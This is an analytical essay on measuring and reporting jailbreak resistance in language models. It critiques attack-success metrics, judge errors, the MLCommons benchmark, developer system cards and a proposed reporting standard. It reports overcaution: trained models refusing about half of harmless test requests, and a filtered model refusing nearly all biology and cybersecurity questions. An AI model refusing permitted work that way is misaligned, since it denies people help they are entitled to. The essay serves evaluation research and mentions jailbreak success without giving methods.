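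The 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Without any attack, models answered 31% to 52% of them, and more than 80% in some categories. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. Many of the ten only asked whether the model could do something. The high success rate for political activities is therefore weak evidence that the guardrail is easy to bypass.

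Comparing success rates across categories is risky even when every request is harmful, because the requests in one category may be easier to get answered than those in another. Using real traffic avoids this problem if the aim is to learn which kind of harmful answer users get more often.

The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. In the same study, judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models. Testers who use one judge for every system therefore also need its error rates for each system and each kind of attack.

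### A common benchmark

One reply is that buyers and regulators need some comparison now, and that a rough common test is better than each developer's own figures. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* is an attempt at such a test. It keeps the attack success rate, despite its known problems, because the metric is widely used, easy to interpret and allows comparison with earlier work.

The benchmark covers eight open models and 11 hazard categories, with 24 requests in each category. Every model receives the requests as written (the baseline) and in versions transformed by known attacks, 11 of which count towards the results. There are no follow-up turns.

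A group of judge models gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. A response can therefore count as unsafe without giving any usable help, so the resulting rates are not comparable with those from tests that require a useful answer.

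The Resilience Gap is the unsafe rate under attack minus the baseline rate:

| Hazard | Under attack | Baseline | Resilience Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent crimes | 16.67% | 1.56% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 17.85% | 3.65% | 14.20 |
| Non-violent crimes | 20.45% | 8.85% | 11.59 |
| Sex-related crimes | 16.87% | 7.29% | 9.58 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 14.78% | 5.21% | 9.57 |
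| Intellectual property | 22.66% | 14.06% | 8.60 |
| Defamation | 19.74% | 11.46% | 8.29 |
| Hate | 21.79% | 17.71% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 20.60% | 17.71% | 2.89 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 16.05% | 14.06% | 1.99 |
| Sexual content | 17.67% | 20.31% | −2.64 |
| Overall | 18.65% | 11.08% | 7.57 |

The rates under attack are within eight points of each other, so the gap between them and the baseline rates depends largely on the baseline. The gap is widest for violent crimes and weapons because the models almost always handled those requests safely when they were stated plainly. A model that answered every plain request would have a gap of zero or less, however weak its guardrail, so the gap means little unless the report also gives both rates.

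The overall gap also combines very different models. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones, which implies an average of about −0.5 for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than at baseline. The results don't show whether these models recognised the attacks and refused, whether they failed to understand the disguised requests, or whether the judges failed to decode their answers.

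The earlier version 0.5 reported a gap of 19.8 points. MLCommons warns against reading the fall to 7.57 points as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judges all changed.

### How uncertain are the benchmark's figures?

The results come without margins of error. Every baseline rate in the table matches a whole number of unsafe responses out of 192, which is one response from each of eight models to each of 24 requests. The rate for violent crimes is 3 out of 192, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 4.5% if the responses are independent. For the bottom four hazards in the table, the gap is smaller than the baseline's own margin of error of about five or six percentage points.

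MLCommons decided not to publish each model's results by hazard until it can attach margins of error. With one baseline response to each of 24 requests in a category, a model that gave no unsafe responses could still have a true unsafe rate of up to about 12%.

The selection of requests also complicates comparison. The team ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. It then favoured prompts that most models handled safely, and two reviewers chose 24 per hazard. Every chosen request had therefore drawn an unsafe response from at least 17% of the models during screening, but the baseline rate in the main test was 11%. Some of the models were different in the main test, but some of the drop is probably a selection effect, because a prompt could qualify through two chance responses or two judge errors.

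The judges' published error rates can't apply to the main test. If the judges flagged 37.9% of harmless responses and 83.6% of harmful ones, they would flag at least 37.9% of all responses, but they flagged only 18.65% under attack. The error rates come from 859 hand-labelled responses to 15 requests, and those responses must have differed from the ones in the main test, perhaps by being harder to judge. The size of the judges' error in the main test is therefore unknown. The hand labels are also uncertain, because nine people labelled 40 of the responses but only one person labelled the rest.

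The relative grades mentioned earlier should reduce this error but not remove it, because even an error that is the same for every model does not cancel out of a ratio. MLCommons divides each model's unsafe rate by that of a reference model. Models with an unsafe rate above 0.1% get a grade from "Very Good", for a ratio of 0.5 or less, to "Poor", for 3 or more. Suppose the true rates are 5% for the reference and 15% for another model, a ratio of 3. A judge that catches every harmful response but also flags 10% of harmless ones would measure 14.5% and 23.5%, a ratio of 1.6, and the grade would rise from "Poor" to "Fair".

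The order of the two models stays the same in this example, which is the best argument for a rough benchmark. Such a benchmark removes mismatches in requests and attempts, and it can reveal large differences between models if the judge makes similar errors on all of them. It is much less reliable for measuring small differences or how often a model gives harmful answers.

### What Anthropic reports

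Developers must state in their safety reports which system they tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards, and notes which version each evaluation used. The standard safety tests used Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while the general public gets Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it handled them better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt. The same model can therefore have at least three success rates, depending on the filters and instructions around it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newer pair.

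For prompt injection, Anthropic reports success rates at several budgets, the success rate per attempt, and the number of scenarios in which every attempt failed. These figures are much more informative than a single percentage, as the earlier comparison of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 showed.

Verbal descriptions are harder to compare than numbers. Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards of the earlier Fable 5 as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The strength of such a statement depends on how many hours the testers worked or how many attempts they made, and on what access they had.

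A percentage can be ambiguous if the report doesn't state how many attempts the attacker was allowed. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter on Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". An attacker who keeps trying will eventually get through if the filter's misses are random, but repeating a blocked request will never work if the filter always misses the same requests.

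Outside testers have also had to decide what counts as a refusal. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis included these fallback answers in its capability scores, while another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On a test of long tasks for AI agents, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log, not in the response, so a tester who read only the responses would have missed it. Guardrail testers have to make the same choice, because they could count a harmless fallback answer as a refusal by Fable 5 or as a safe answer by the whole system.

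### Why harmless requests belong in the report

A program that replies "no" to every message has an attack success rate of 0% after any number of attempts. A filter that blocks a random 90% of all messages can also look good, because it divides every compliance probability by ten, so an attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts. But it also blocks 90% of harmless requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* acknowledges that a system that does nothing is trivially safe, and that developers may train models to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless.

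Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They trained two small models to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision, such as "comply" or "refuse", before writing a reply. The training rewarded either the correct decision or a response that a judge model considered safe. The table shows the share of safe responses, averaged over five tests with multi-turn conversations, and the share of harmless requests refused in two tests of unnecessary refusal, XSTest and XSB:

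| Model | Safe responses | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on XSB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward for the decision | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward from a judge | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, reward for the decision | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, reward from a judge | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

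The trained models were much safer, but most of them refused about half of the harmless requests in XSB, even though half of the training conversations were harmless. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which is hard to reconcile with the XSB results. But the tests are designed to find unnecessary refusals, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer.

The trade-off between safety and over-refusal depends on the training method. Another method that Ma and colleagues tested on Llama raised the share of safe responses to 67.2% and lowered refusals on XSTest to 8.4%, although refusals on XSB rose slightly to 33.2%. If a report gives only the share of safe responses, readers can't tell whether a guardrail recognises harmful requests better or simply refuses more.

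Small changes in the refusal rate affect many people because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of a million daily requests are harmful. A stricter filter that cuts the probability of complying with these from 10% to 1% prevents nine harmful answers a day, if each attacker asks once. If it also raises the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0.1% to 0.5%, it blocks about 4,000 more harmless requests a day. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how bad the nine answers would be.

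Testers need to measure the attack success rate and the rate of refusing harmless requests on the same system, with the same filters and settings. Otherwise a developer could report a low attack success rate with a strict filter and a low refusal rate without it, although no user gets both. The refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests are tested. Anthropic reported very low rates of unnecessary refusal for Fable 5 in areas such as user wellbeing and bias, while *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI found Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both results can be true because the filters target biology and cybersecurity. A guardrail test on biological weapons therefore needs harmless biology questions for comparison.

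### A reporting standard

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a test measures, choosing quantities that are worth comparing, checking that the requests are really harmful, and reporting judge errors for each system and attack. The evidence on repeated attempts, sampling error and unnecessary refusals adds several more items:

| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
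| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Model version, system prompt, filters, fallback models and test dates | Readers apply the result to a system with different protection |
| Sampling | Temperature and other decoding settings | A test at temperature zero hides rare harmful answers |
| Requests | Source, method of selection, groups of related requests and definition of success | Harmless or near-identical requests distort the rate |
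| Attempts | Maximum per request, division between new wordings and repeated samples, use of earlier responses, and stopping rule | One attack gets 392 tries and another gets one |
| Budgets | Success rates at several numbers of attempts | The ranking reverses at a budget that the report leaves out |
| Counts | Attempts and harmful answers for each request | An average hides a few requests that nearly always succeed |
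| Judge | Error rates for each system and attack, with the number of hand labels | Judge errors look like differences in safety |
| Intervals | Method, and whether they cover the listed requests or all similar ones | Chance differences look real |
| Unbroken requests | Their number, and the attempts made at each | Readers treat "not yet answered" as "never answered" |
| Harmless requests | Refusal rate on related subjects under the same settings | A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score |

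Most of this requires little beyond record-keeping. If attempts don't depend on earlier responses, one run at the largest budget also gives the success rate at every smaller one. If they do, the tester can record the attempt at which each request first succeeded, as in the call-by-call curves of He and colleagues. Developers can publish the counts under anonymous request numbers without revealing the prompts. It is harder to measure the judge's error rates, which requires hand labels for every system, and to assemble a large set of unrelated requests.

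### One result, reported badly and well

If a developer announced that its new guardrail blocks 99% of jailbreak attempts, the statement could be accurate and still leave out nearly everything an outsider needs to compare that rate with others.

A better report of the same invented test would start with the setup. Testers drew 200 harmful requests at random from a pool of 2,000 that specialists had written. They sent them to version 4.2 of the assistant, with its usual system prompt and both filters on, at its default temperature of 1. An attacking model wrote 100 new wordings of each request without seeing any responses, and the assistant answered each wording once. The testers completed all 100 attempts even when an early one succeeded. The results were:

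| Attempts allowed per request | Requests with a harmful answer | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 3.5% to 8.2% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 15% to 26% |

The intervals apply to the whole pool of requests. Those for one and ten attempts come from resampling whole requests, and the one for 100 attempts is a Clopper-Pearson interval.

The report would also give the counts. Of the 200 requests, 160 never yielded a harmful answer, 24 yielded one each, ten yielded four each, and the other six yielded 16, 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. The total is 200 harmful answers in 20,000 attempts, which gives the 99% figure. For each of the 160 requests that never yielded a harmful answer, the test shows only that p is probably below 3%.

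An automated judge flagged 260 of 20,000 responses as harmful. People read all 260 and confirmed 200, then read a random 2,000 of the 19,740 unflagged responses and found no harmful ones. With 95% confidence, the judge missed no more than about 30 harmful responses among the 19,740. Thirty more would raise the success rate per attempt only from 1.0% to 1.15%. But if each came from a different request that had no confirmed harmful response, the success rate at 100 attempts would rise from 20% to 35%.

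Finally, the testers sent the same system 1,000 harmless requests on the same subjects. It refused 60, or 6.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 7.7%.

Six requests account for 136 of the 200 harmful answers. If the developer blocked those six completely, it could announce that the guardrail now stops 99.7% of attempts, but an attacker with 100 attempts per request would still succeed on 17% of requests, down from 20%.
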